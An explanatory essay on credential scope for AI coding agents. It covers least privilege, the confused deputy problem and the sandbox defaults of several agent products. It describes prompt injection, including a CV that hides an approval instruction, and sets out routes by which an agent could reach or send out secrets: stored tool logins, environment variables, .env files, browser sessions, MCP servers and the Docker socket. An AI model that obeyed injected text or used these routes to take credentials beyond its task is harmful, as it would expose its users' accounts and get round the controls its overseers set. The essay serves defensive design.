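# Should coding agents hold broad credentials by default?

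## What is a credential, and why do coding agents raise a new question about it?

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks by repeatedly reading files, running commands and calling online services. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are examples. A person uses ordinary language to describe a job, such as fixing a bug or adding a page to a website, and the agent works out the steps and takes them.

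Some of those steps involve systems that restrict access, such as a private code repository, a company database or an account with a cloud provider. To get in, the agent needs a credential, which is anything that proves to a system that it should allow a request. Passwords, access tokens and logged-in sessions are all credentials. NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines the term more generally in its glossary as "evidence attesting to one's right to credit or authority."

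Somebody has to decide which credentials the agent gets. The easiest option is to let it use all of its user's credentials, at all times and for any task. Whether that should be the default is only partly a new question, since computer scientists were writing in the 1970s about how much authority a program should have.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program that acts on the text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex:

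1. The program sends the model a prompt, which contains the user's request and a list of the tools available.
2. The model replies either with a message for the user or with a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again.
4. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user.

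One request can set off hundreds of these calls. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a small example. When a user types "fix the failing tests," the agent might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again to check the edit. The user doesn't have to name any file or command. The model chooses each step based on the result of the last one.

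The agent in that example doesn't need a credential if the code and tests are on the user's own machine. But if the tests fail because a private library has changed or a cloud database has lost a column, the agent needs a credential to access that library or database. It also needs one if it has to push its finished fix to a shared repository.

### Scope, lifetime and holder

Four kinds of credential come up constantly in software work.

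- An API key is a string of characters that a program sends along with its requests to an online service, for example a mapping or translation service.
- A GitHub personal access token takes the place of a password when a program works with GitHub, a site where developers store and share code.
- A cloud role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a while. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers roles for tasks such as letting one company's auditor look into another company's account.
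- An SSH key is a secret file that lets a person or program log in to a remote computer and run commands there.

Credentials differ in what they permit, how long they last and who can use them, and these differences matter when deciding which ones to give an agent.

Scope is the set of actions and resources that a credential permits. It can vary widely even within one product, as GitHub's tokens show. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a "classic" token can reach every repository its owner can reach, including everything in the organisations the owner belongs to. The owner can limit the kinds of action it permits, but can't confine it to one repository. With the newer "fine-grained" token, the owner picks particular repositories and particular permissions, such as reading the code without changing it. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens wherever they will work,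 though some jobs still require a classic token.

SSH keys can be narrower still. *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)*, guidance for NIST by Ylonen, Turner and colleagues (2015), describes a key that works from only one network address and can run only the command that prints the date. It also reports that few people took such care, and that the accounts behind these keys often granted far more access than anyone needed.

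A credential is broad when it allows much more than the task requires, so whether it is broad depends partly on the task. A token that can change every repository in a company is about right for renaming something in all of them, but far too broad for correcting a typo in one.

A credential's lifetime matters because a leaked credential stays useful to a thief until it expires or somebody cancels it. GitHub lets users create tokens that never expire, unless their organisation forbids it. The temporary credentials that come with a cloud role, by contrast, last from a few minutes to several hours, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, and AWS stops recognising them once they expire. AWS's *IAM roles* gives twelve hours as the maximum for a role session, after which a program that still needs access has to request it again. Long-lived credentials almost automatically create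 standing access, which is access that exists all the time, whether or not a task needs it.

Anyone who can present a credential can use it, and this is often a larger group than its owner has in mind. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys* describes API keys as "bearer credentials", meaning that a service accepts a key from anyone who has it. SSH keys work the same way, since any person or process with the key file can log in. People usually protect their own SSH keys with a passphrase or keep them on a smartcard. For automated jobs, as Ylonen and colleagues note, the key usually sits on the disk unencrypted because nobody is there to type a passphrase.

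An agent that runs under a person's account can generally read the files that person can read, including keys, and use the sessions that person has open. Through this inherited access, the agent holds credentials that nobody consciously gave it. It also makes a service's records less clear, because when a person and an agent use the same token, their actions appear to come from one user.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

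The standard advice on how much access a program should have comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). Its opening section, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, sets out eight design principles for secure systems. One is least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." In an airline example from the same section, reservation agents can make and cancel bookings, and boarding agents can also print the passenger list for their own flights. The airline may withhold the list from reservation agents so that police requests for it go to the right level of management.

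Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that least privilege primarily limits the damage from "an accident or error," though people tend to think of it as a defence against attackers. The principle therefore applies even when an agent makes a mistake without being attacked. They also mention that it leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a privilege.

Another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, applies even more directly to coding agents. Under this principle, a system should deny access by default and list the conditions under which access is permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone sets up such a system wrongly, a legitimate request fails, the user complains, and someone fixes it. But when a system allows access by default and someone forgets to list an exception, everything keeps working, and the gap can stay open for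 years.

Thirteen years later, Hardy (1988) described a different sort of failure in *The Confused Deputy*. The "nearly true story" took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Engineers wanted the compiler to record which language features people used, so they gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which held the statistics file and also the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one user typed in the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

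Hardy concluded that the compiler ran on authority from two sources, the user who started it and the company that installed it, and couldn't keep them apart. That makes it a confused deputy: a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf, though they lack that authority themselves. Nobody had to steal a password. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and in Hardy's account it became wrong when the engineers added the extra permission.

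Least privilege would have only partly prevented this. The compiler needed to write one file but had permission to write to a whole directory, so a narrower grant would have saved the billing records. A user could still have typed in the name of the statistics file and erased its contents. A narrower scope limits what a confused deputy can damage, though the deputy can still be led to misuse the permission it has. Hardy preferred to change how programs refer to files, by having the user hand the compiler a "capability," a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. Someone without a capability for the billing file then cannot direct the compiler to it.

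Language models are unusually easy to confuse because current models enforce no boundary, inside a prompt, between instructions they should follow and material they should only read. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate.

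An older attack of this kind worked because databases ran text typed into web forms as commands, and programmers fixed it by sending the text and the commands separately. In a post, David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers both to limit what it can do and to try to keep malicious text away from it.

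### What an agent changes

Companies have been giving credentials to programs for decades. A typical case is a script that copies a database to a backup server every night. The script runs only the commands somebody wrote in advance, so an administrator can read it, see that it needs to read one database and write to one folder, and issue a key that permits exactly that. The key that can only print the date is an extreme case of the same method, which works because the administrator knows the command beforehand.

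Nobody can review a coding agent's steps before it runs, because it chooses them as it works. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) contrasts earlier software agents, which chose from a predefined set of actions, with current ones, which turn a goal into a plan, select tools, and revise the plan as results come in. Much of what a coding agent reads along the way was written by strangers, including bug reports, documentation for other people's libraries, web pages, and error messages. All of this text goes into the same prompt as the user's request.

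Over-broad credentials were a risk long before coding agents existed. Hardy's compiler was an ordinary program, and Ylonen and colleagues were already complaining about over-generous keys for automated jobs. If the backup script's key could also delete the database, that power would normally go unused unless someone stole the key or an odd bug triggered the deletion. An agent with the same key can choose any action the key permits each time it goes round the loop. It might delete the database as an apparently sensible step towards its goal, or because it read an instruction to do so on a web page.

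Least privilege is difficult to apply more strictly to agents, though doing so is the obvious response. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things. Its developer picks the permissions it needs from a list, the user sees them when installing it, and an outsider can examine the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent works from an instruction in plain language, with no app developer to pick permissions and no access policy written for that instruction.

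Their example is a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, another site for storing code and tracking problems with it, to say that the work is done. Once the user has made the request, the right policy is easy to state. The agent may open issue 745 and write in the comment box, but access nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent now needs different access, and it has already read a page that anyone might have written on. Wiping its memory and working out a new policy would be secure, but the agent would forget what it had been doing. If it keeps its memory, a stranger's text could influence what it is allowed to do next.

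Designers also can't simply forbid an agent from changing course in response to something it has read. If issue 745 turns out to depend on another issue and the agent decides to summarise both, most users would be pleased. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that this useful behaviour and a prompt injection work through the same mechanism, and differ in where the new instruction came from and how far it extends the task. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated part of this problem when they observed that fixed permissions are fairly easy to design, and that much of the complexity arises when running programs need to request changes to them.

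Much of the appeal of broad access comes from the difficulty of predicting what an agent will need, since an agent with access to everything won't get stuck for lack of a credential. People usually argue from the true premise that agents need credentials to do useful work to the conclusion that agents should have their users' full access by default. But whether an agent may use a credential at all is a separate question from whether it should hold a broad one by default. The default here is whatever the agent can reach if nobody changes a setting or makes a decision.

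Someone can think a coding agent should have some access without thinking it should hold broad credentials by default. An agent that has to send a fix to one repository needs permission to write to that repository, perhaps for an hour. That doesn't mean it needs a token for every repository its user can open, or one that still works next year. The agent may not even need to hold the token itself. Google Cloud already advises developers to keep API keys out of the apps that people install. Instead, the app sends its request to a server, which adds the key.

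## What can coding agents reach by default today?

What a coding agent can reach by default depends largely on where it runs. An agent on a developer's own machine starts with that developer's access, though the vendor may restrict it. A hosted agent runs on a temporary computer in the cloud and starts with a copy of the repository and whatever else someone has put there. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor each come in both forms, and GitHub offers Copilot as a command-line agent and a separate cloud agent.

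### On a developer's own machine

An agent started from a terminal inherits its user's access. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* says a shell command "can do anything your user account can do", which includes deleting files and pushing code. The agent can also use any cloud login that is still valid, and the office network if the laptop is on it.

Vendors limit this access in two ways. The agent can ask permission before it acts, though an approved command usually runs with all of the user's access. The vendor can also supply a sandbox, in which the operating system or a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) limits which files and networks a program can reach. These limits still apply if the user approves an unwise command.

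Claude Code has a sandbox, but it is off by default. According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, a user turns it on by typing a command or editing a settings file. The agent's commands can then write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. No internet domains are allowed at first, so contacting a new one normally requires approval.

Turning the sandbox on does much less to hide credentials. Sandboxed commands can still read almost the whole computer, and Anthropic warns that this includes credential files. The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to block, so the SSH key folder and the file where AWS's tools store their keys stay readable until the user blocks them in the settings.

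Even then, the block applies only to shell commands. Claude Code has separate tools for reading and editing files, which run outside the sandbox and follow their own permission rules. Blocking sandboxed commands from the SSH folder therefore doesn't block the file-reading tool. Hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session, also run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. So do local MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. These servers often hold credentials of their own.

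Commands can also run without a sandbox after the user turns it on. Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed on Windows, unless the user installs it inside Microsoft's Linux layer, and on any machine that lacks a required component. An administrator can make it refuse to start instead, but that isn't the default. If the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may retry it outside the sandbox, usually after asking.

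Codex starts out more restricted. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, its local sandbox is on by default, blocks network access, and lets commands write only to the current workspace. Codex must ask before exceeding those limits. Even the folder where Git, the standard version-control program, keeps a project's history is read-only, so Codex can edit code freely but needs approval to commit it.

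Codex also restricts reading less than writing. Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access* describes an agent that can read files across the user's computer but write only in the workspace. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Secrets Defence*, points out that Codex can open a file of passwords as ordinary text and add it to the prompt. The passwords then go to OpenAI's servers with the rest of the prompt, even though the commands Codex runs on the laptop cannot send them anywhere.

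Copilot's command-line agent also leaves its sandbox off until the user enables it. Without the sandbox, the agent can by default access the working folder and the system's temporary folder, and it needs approval for every web address. For shell commands, though, Copilot applies these rules by searching the command's text for anything that looks like a path or an address. GitHub acknowledges that this misses some cases, such as an address inside a configuration file that the command reads. Similarly, a command that runs a project's test script may contain no path, so the search would miss a key file that the script opens.

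With the sandbox on, Copilot's restrictions are almost the reverse of Claude Code's. Commands can't access most of the home folder but can make outbound internet connections, according to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*. They get placeholders instead of the user's real GitHub login. They can still read the settings of developer tools, and GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* says these include access tokens for package registries, the sites from which programs download libraries.

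To steal a key through an agent, an attacker generally needs the agent to read it and then send it somewhere. Claude Code's and Codex's sandboxes mainly restrict the sending, while Copilot's mainly restricts the reading. Anthropic's documentation recommends restricting both. Even in Copilot's sandbox, commands can by default read a package-registry token on the laptop and connect to the internet.

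### In a hosted environment

Hosted agents start without the old keys that can build up in a user's home folder. Each session of Claude Code on the web gets a fresh virtual machine with a clone of the repository. Anthropic states in its November 2026 documentation that a proxy authenticates on the session's behalf and that Git credentials and signing keys stay outside the machine, so a search of the entire disk wouldn't find the user's GitHub token.

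Some other credentials can still reach the agent through environment variables, which are named values that a system passes to the programs it runs. Anthropic lets users set these variables, and any command the agent runs can read nearly all of them, as can anyone else who uses that environment. Anthropic warns users not to put secrets there and offers a separate store for keys that the agent can use without seeing.

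Network access is limited by default, but the list of allowed domains has more than a hundred entries. One entry covers every address under amazonaws.com, where any AWS customer can rent storage. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* tells users not to allow even the storage addresses for a single AWS region, because an attacker could get the agent to send data to any storage account there.

A credential can be broad even when it is hidden from the agent. Users can connect GitHub to Claude Code on the web with a setup command that sends Anthropic the token already on their laptop. According to Anthropic, a session they start can then access any repository that token can, though the proxy passes on GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to that session. The proxy blocks the agent from deleting branches, which are parallel versions of the code, but doesn't restrict which ones the agent can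 update. The agent could therefore push straight to the main branch unless the repository's owner has set rules on GitHub to prevent it.

Copilot's cloud agent can push to only one branch, which is either a new one that GitHub creates for the task or, if someone calls the agent into an existing pull request (a proposal to merge changes), that request's branch. GitHub also prevents it from running Git's push command directly. A firewall is on by default, with an allowlist for downloading libraries, but GitHub cautions that it doesn't cover MCP servers or the steps that set up the environment. Administrators can give the agent more credentials. Collab365's *GitHub adds organization secrets for Copilot cloud agents* describes a category of secrets that an organisation can share across repositories so that its agents can reach private resources.

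OpenAI splits a Codex cloud task into two phases. Setup scripts run first, with full internet access and any secrets the user has configured. OpenAI then removes the secrets and turns off internet access before the agent starts. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, ordinary environment variables stay for the whole task, so the agent can still see a key stored as a variable instead of a secret. If a setup script copied a secret into a file, the agent could presumably read that too. When the agent finishes, it shows the user its changes, and the user decides whether to open a pull request.

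Cursor's hosted agent has the loosest defaults of the four. It runs in an isolated virtual machine with internet access on, and it executes every terminal command without asking, whereas Cursor's desktop agent asks before each one. The hosted agent can read any secret stored as an environment variable. For sensitive keys, Cursor offers a "runtime secret", which it replaces with a placeholder in the agent's transcript and command results, but programs in the environment still receive the real value.

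| Product and date of documentation | Sandbox | Network | Credentials within reach | Where it can push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, local (October 2026) | Off | The user's own connection, subject to approval | Whatever the user's account can read | Wherever the user can, subject to approval |
| Codex, local (June 2026) | On | Off | Files the user can read | Nowhere without approval |
| Copilot CLI (November 2026) | Off | Approval for each web address, with gaps | Whatever an approved command can read | Wherever the user can, subject to approval |
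| Claude Code on the web (November 2026) | Hosted virtual machine | Limited to a long allowlist | Environment variables, but not the real GitHub credentials | Any branch that GitHub's rules allow; no tags or deletions |
| Codex cloud (April–June 2026) | Hosted container | Off once the agent starts | Environment variables, but not secrets | Nowhere; the user decides whether to open a pull request |
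| Copilot cloud agent (April–August 2026) | Hosted environment | Limited by a firewall and allowlist | Secrets that administrators supply for agents | One branch |
| Cursor cloud agent (September 2026) | Hosted virtual machine | On | Environment variables | Repositories where the user gives Cursor's GitHub app write access |

Cloud agents aren't always more restricted than local ones. Cursor's hosted agent has network access by default, while Codex on a laptop does not. Access to credentials differs more consistently between the two settings. An agent on a laptop can reach credentials unless someone removes or blocks them, while a hosted environment contains few unless someone adds them.

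The hosted arrangement is therefore closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, which deny access unless it is explicitly granted. Somebody notices a missing key because the build breaks, but an unnecessary key on a laptop causes no failure that would alert anyone to it.

### Less obvious routes to a credential

A developer asked to list the credentials on a laptop would probably think of passwords and SSH keys. An agent may have several other routes:

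- Command-line tools stay logged in. After a developer signs in once to GitHub's `gh` or a cloud provider's tool, the tool saves the login and reuses it. An agent that runs the tool acts as that developer without seeing a token. Some of these tools fail inside Claude Code's sandbox on a Mac, and one fix in Anthropic's documentation is to run them outside it, with their stored credentials.
- Environment variables pass from a terminal to the programs started in it. If a developer sets a database password for one job and then starts an agent in the same window, the agent generally gets the password too. Codex filters out variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names by default, according to Vaughan, but a database address with a password inside it could have a name like DATABASE_URL.
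- Many projects keep local keys in a text file called `.env`. The file usually sits in the project folder, which all three local sandboxes leave open by default. A fresh clone in the cloud won't contain it unless someone has committed it to the repository. Claude Code sometimes uploads a local repository instead of cloning one, and it then leaves out uncommitted changes to files with names like `.env`, except on Windows, where it uploads changes to any file that Git tracks.
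- An MCP server can use its own credential on the agent's behalf. The agent may have no password for the company database and still be able to query it through a server that does. Copilot's local sandbox confines these servers by default, but Claude Code's doesn't.
- Browsers stay logged in to email, cloud consoles and company tools. If a user lets Claude control the screen, it works on the real desktop, where those sessions are already open. Claude Code asks for permission for each app, but a browser is a single app with access to many accounts.
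- Other programs on the machine can act for the agent. Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, takes commands through a local connection called a socket. Anthropic warns that letting a sandboxed command use this socket effectively gives it access to the whole machine.

Most of these routes don't involve copying a key. Searching a laptop for files that contain secrets would miss the browser sessions and the MCP servers, and might miss a login that a tool keeps in the system's password store.

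### The vendors' reasons

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that coding agents have "limited usefulness" without access to the user's files, shell and network. It also argues for keeping credentials out of sandboxes altogether, because credentials that never enter a sandbox can't leak from it, whether through a careless user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected route to its goal. These positions are compatible, since the argument for local access is about files, commands and connections. Agents with that access can also reach credentials because they happen to be stored on the same disk.

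OpenAI has described a similar trade-off in bringing Codex to Windows. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's summary, its engineers had no robust sandbox to build on and faced a choice between too much access and too little function, so they built their own sandbox. OpenAI keeps the internet off in the cloud version because of the risks of prompt injection, leaked code or secrets, and malware, according to its *Agent internet access*. OpenAI also reports that its own staff don't run Codex with open-ended outbound access, and that unfamiliar domains need approval.

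GitHub says it uses a firewall for its cloud agent to reduce the risk of leaking code and secrets. Cursor accepts more of that risk in return for speed. It runs commands automatically so that the agent can keep testing and correcting its work. Cursor warns that an attacker could trick the agent into uploading code to a malicious site.

Compatibility probably explains some of the looser defaults on laptops. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice for its sandbox lists many things that break. Docker doesn't work inside it, most database clients can't connect, and on a Mac, Git can't connect when it logs in with an SSH key. A developer who ran into all three problems might well turn the sandbox back off. GitHub says its sandbox leaves package-registry tokens readable so that installs and builds work. Users can turn that access off, but they then have to grant access by hand to each location their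 tools need.

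## Does useful work require broad credentials?

The vendors justify local access by arguing that an agent can't do much without files, commands and network connections. People make a similar case about credentials. According to Okta's *Phishing the agent*, agents need accounts, databases and online services to be useful, and in practice this means handing over the "keys to the kingdom." Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, intends this as a warning, but a developer in a hurry could take the same reasoning as grounds for granting broad credentials.

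### The case for broad access

The first argument for broad credentials is that it is hard to predict what access a coding task will need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to read descriptions of office tasks and choose the permissions for each. The model withheld a necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 23%.

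A missing permission can stall an agent's work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, 12% of the time it was to request missing credentials or access. If that happens overnight, the agent may wait until morning for a reply. Carrying on without the permission can be worse. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents hindered by security rules seldom gave up early and more often ran out of time or produced a wrong answer.

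Restrictions can also drive people to unofficial tools. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy head of information security, warns security teams in *Zero risk isn't the job* that if they say no to agents, staff will use them anyway, with no monitoring and usually no off switch. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns companies about controls that make legitimate work difficult.

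Developers often have broad access already, so withholding a permission from an agent can seem pointless when the person running it could take the same action by hand.

The last argument for broad credentials is that as agents improve, restricting them means giving up more useful work. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have "rejected out of hand" the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service. Such access is now routine, and Anthropic says it makes its developers more productive. It argues that once agents can do work that used to need a person or a whole team, the case for using them becomes much stronger, as long as developers can make the products safe. Restrictions could already affect a lot of work. In a study of sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic found that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with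 it.

Anthropic's statement isn't evidence that agents need broad credentials, because an agent can take down a service if it controls only that service. The statement mostly shows how much damage Anthropic is prepared to risk. The same article describes the engineering problem as how to cap the blast radius, the most damage that one failure could do. Anthropic also does much of its ordinary coding without this kind of access. Clinton reports that, as of July 2026, an internal agent system wrote more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff and agents submitted for review. That system runs in temporary virtual machines with no connection to the keys and accounts for production (the live systems that customers use), and a person reviews the code before it is merged.

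### A simulation of the trade-off

Auth0, which belongs to Okta, tried to measure how usefulness and exposure to attack rise together. Its *Agents Can Either Be Useful or Secure* reports on 10,000 simulated attacks against several types of agent. Agents that could reach many services were useful, but a prompt injection could spread from one of those services to the next. The agents that resisted attack were little more than single-purpose apps, and Auth0 describes an agent with access to only one system as "safe but useless."

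It's hard to know how much weight to give this result because Auth0 doesn't say which models it used, what the attacks were or how it scored usefulness. Okta published the same result with no further detail. Both companies recommend their own authorization products as the solution, so they have a commercial reason to make the problem look severe.

The result also concerns only one kind of breadth, the number of services an agent can reach. By that measure, an agent that reads from five services for ten minutes would score the same as one with permanent administrator rights on all five. "Useless" is too strong for coding, since an agent that can work on only one repository can still fix bugs there. Auth0 itself recommends changing an agent's permissions to fit the job it is doing, rather than giving it broad access.

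### Four gaps in the argument

Even if agents need credentials for much of their work, concluding that they should hold broad ones by default would mean ignoring four distinctions.

An agent can trigger an authenticated action without holding the credential it requires. GitHub's Agentic Workflows runs coding agents inside GitHub's automation service, and according to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent has no access to secrets. It reads the repository through a separate container that holds the GitHub token. The agent's proposed changes go into a queue. After the agent finishes, other software checks the queue against rules set by the workflow's author, such as a maximum of three pull requests, and removes any secrets before GitHub applies the changes.

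GitHub acknowledges that this arrangement involves a tradeoff. Coding agents need compilers, scripts and other tools, so GitHub had to let the agent see much of the host machine's disk, with some folders hidden. The agent can also cause trouble without access to any secrets, for example by flooding a project with pointless pull requests. Even when a credential is kept from the agent, someone still has to decide how much the agent should be able to do with it.

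Needing some access does not mean needing broad access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that connects to GitHub through an MCP server. If the user signs in with a classic token that covers repositories, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository the user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

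One objection is that the least access a task needs isn't always well defined. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, studied the tables in which Microsoft and Google list the operations that each permission allows. Xu grouped related operations into tasks and looked for the smallest set of permissions that would cover each task. About 30% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data, had no single smallest set, compared with about 3% for Google.

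One of Xu's examples involves reading basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. A developer could grant a permission that covers 286 operations, some of which change data, or a read-only permission that covers 565. Neither permission includes everything in the other, so the developer has to decide whether to worry more about damage or disclosure. Software can't make that decision without being told which matters more. But choosing between two limited permissions gives the developer no reason to grant both, let alone everything else in the account.

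An agent may also need access now that it won't need an hour later. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, after the issue summary, the user asks for a fix to a failing build, which requires permission to write code, and then for something in another repository. Over an afternoon, these needs might add up to something close to a broad credential, even though no single task needs all of it. *Lingering Authority* (2026) uses its title to name access that outlasts the step that justified it. In its example, an agent must copy a timeout setting from one file into another. It needs the second file for only part of the job, but an ordinary list of permitted files would let the agent access it for the whole run.

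Whatever an agent has read stays in its prompt after its permission expires. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose that a session's past access should limit what access it can get later. For instance, a session that had already read both private data and a stranger's text couldn't gain a way to send data out.

Finally, an agent may be able to obtain access without having it by default. Xu notes that the Model Context Protocol recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when a task needs them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise advises that an agent should need explicit authorisation to gain further access, instead of inheriting it from permissions assigned at deployment. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that coding agents routinely start with inherited access.

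This last distinction is the strongest objection to the argument from unpredictability. If nobody can predict what an agent will need, getting more access partway through a task should be quick and easy, but that doesn't mean the agent should start with everything. Anthropic's 12% figure suggests that agents can already recognise when they lack a credential and ask for it. Claude Code normally runs with its user's own access, so the figure also suggests that broad access doesn't eliminate such requests, though agents with narrower access would presumably make more of them.

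### What five common tasks need

Specific jobs make it easier to judge how much access a task needs. The middle column of the table below gives roughly the least access each of the five jobs requires.

| Task | Least access | What the agent can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug under unit tests | A copy of one repository, and permission to open a draft pull request there | Production systems, other repositories, permission to merge |
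| Installing from a private package registry | Permission to download the packages the project uses, during installation | Permission to publish, replace or delete packages |
| Reading production logs | Read-only access to the relevant logs, for as long as the investigation lasts | Permission to change production, access to the customer database |
| Running a database migration | Permission to change the structure of one database, for the length of the migration | Other databases, user accounts, backups |
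| Rotating keys | Permission to create and cancel keys for one named account, and to store the new key | Other accounts' keys, permission to change what the account can do |

Fixing a bug requires the least access, and may require no credentials if the user submits the fix. OpenAI describes a slightly larger job, in which a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a private repository. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, but can't merge it. If the agent follows an instruction in the repository to disable a security test, it can only propose that change.

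A registry token raises a different issue, because the same developer may both install and publish packages. The agent only needs to download packages, and a token that can also publish would let it alter software that other people install.

Clinton describes an agent that Anthropic built to help with security incidents. It could read production logs that contained no personal information, post in the company's Slack, and draft a document about the incident afterwards. It couldn't edit or delete anything. The worst outcome Clinton's team could come up with was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a Slack channel that few people could read.

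In November 2025 the team moved this agent to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause of the fault before any human arrived. It then used Slack to ask a second agent, which could write code, for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it reached production.

Clinton takes this as evidence that the controls worked, and they did. The agent became more useful with the same permissions. But it could also do more than its list of permissions suggested, because it could ask another agent to do things it couldn't do itself. Anyone working out an agent's access has to count the agents and people who will act on its requests.

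A database migration changes a database's structure, for instance by adding a column or splitting a table. A narrow credential helps less here, since an agent that can alter only one database can still delete the wrong column from it. Anthropic observes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that writes to production. Often the agent doesn't need the production credential, because it can write the migration and test it on a copy, and the company's usual deployment system can run it after a person has checked it.

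Rotating keys, which means replacing old keys with new ones, is the most awkward of the five because permission to issue credentials can be a way to gain other permissions. Xu gives a related example from Microsoft Graph, where the task is to list and create the grants that give apps access to data. Either of two permissions is enough. One covers 355 of Graph's endpoints, the addresses to which programs send requests, and the other covers only 11. Microsoft rates both at the highest of its four privilege levels. The narrower one is clearly preferable, but its holder can still give others access.

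None of the five tasks needs everything that a developer can reach, and only the last two need access that could do serious harm in production. Anthropic's usage data is consistent with this. Anthropic sampled almost a million actions that Claude took through its API, about half of them in software engineering, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The figure is rough because Claude classified the actions itself, often with little view of the surrounding system. It also covers actions rather than tasks, and a long task could consist almost entirely of harmless steps but still need one dangerous permission at the end.

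### Where broad access is hard to avoid

Some tasks require broad access. If a library has a security hole, an agent might have to update it in every repository a company owns. A credential with write access to all of them fits that task, and becomes too broad only if the agent still has it after finishing the update.

Diagnosing an unknown fault is similar, since the cause could be in any of a dozen systems. The agent may need to read from all of them, but it doesn't need to change all of them while it looks. Broad read access is still risky, because some of those systems may contain secrets or customers' data.

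Other cases are hard because the service offers no narrower credential. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues make this complaint about OAuth, the standard that many services use to let one program act on a user's account in another. A user may want an agent to send $100 to Bob, but OAuth typically grants permission to make transfers in general. Christodorescu and colleagues note that some systems for fine-grained control don't suit agents that operate a browser or a whole desktop. A logged-in browser session usually lets an agent do everything the user can do on that site.

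Credentials for administrative work are the hardest to narrow. Someone who wants an agent to set up cloud accounts, assign roles or replace keys across a company has to give it power over other people's access. A short time limit and a rule that prevents the agent from increasing its own permissions both help, but the agent will still be powerful while it works.

These exceptions are real, but they are fairly easy to recognise beforehand. A person who asks an agent to reorganise a company's cloud accounts knows that this isn't a routine bug fix and can grant the access for that task. The exceptions would justify a broad default only if most tasks were like them, but much of a developer's week goes to bug fixes, installations and log searches, which don't need broad credentials.

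### The comparison with a human employee

People make mistakes and fall for tricks, and companies trust them with broad access anyway. Anthropic makes part of this point when discussing an exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. It says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing. If a company gives a new engineer access to its production systems in the first week, refusing the same access to an agent that writes better code may look like a double standard.

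Noyan argues that companies assigned people broad access by job role because they couldn't feasibly work out what each person needed for each task, not because broad access was safe. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and set permissions to match. A program can also keep requesting access for each new task, which would exhaust a person.

Broad access for people causes less trouble than it might because they leave most of it unused. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Agents seem more likely to use permissions they don't need. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a set of 544 test scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

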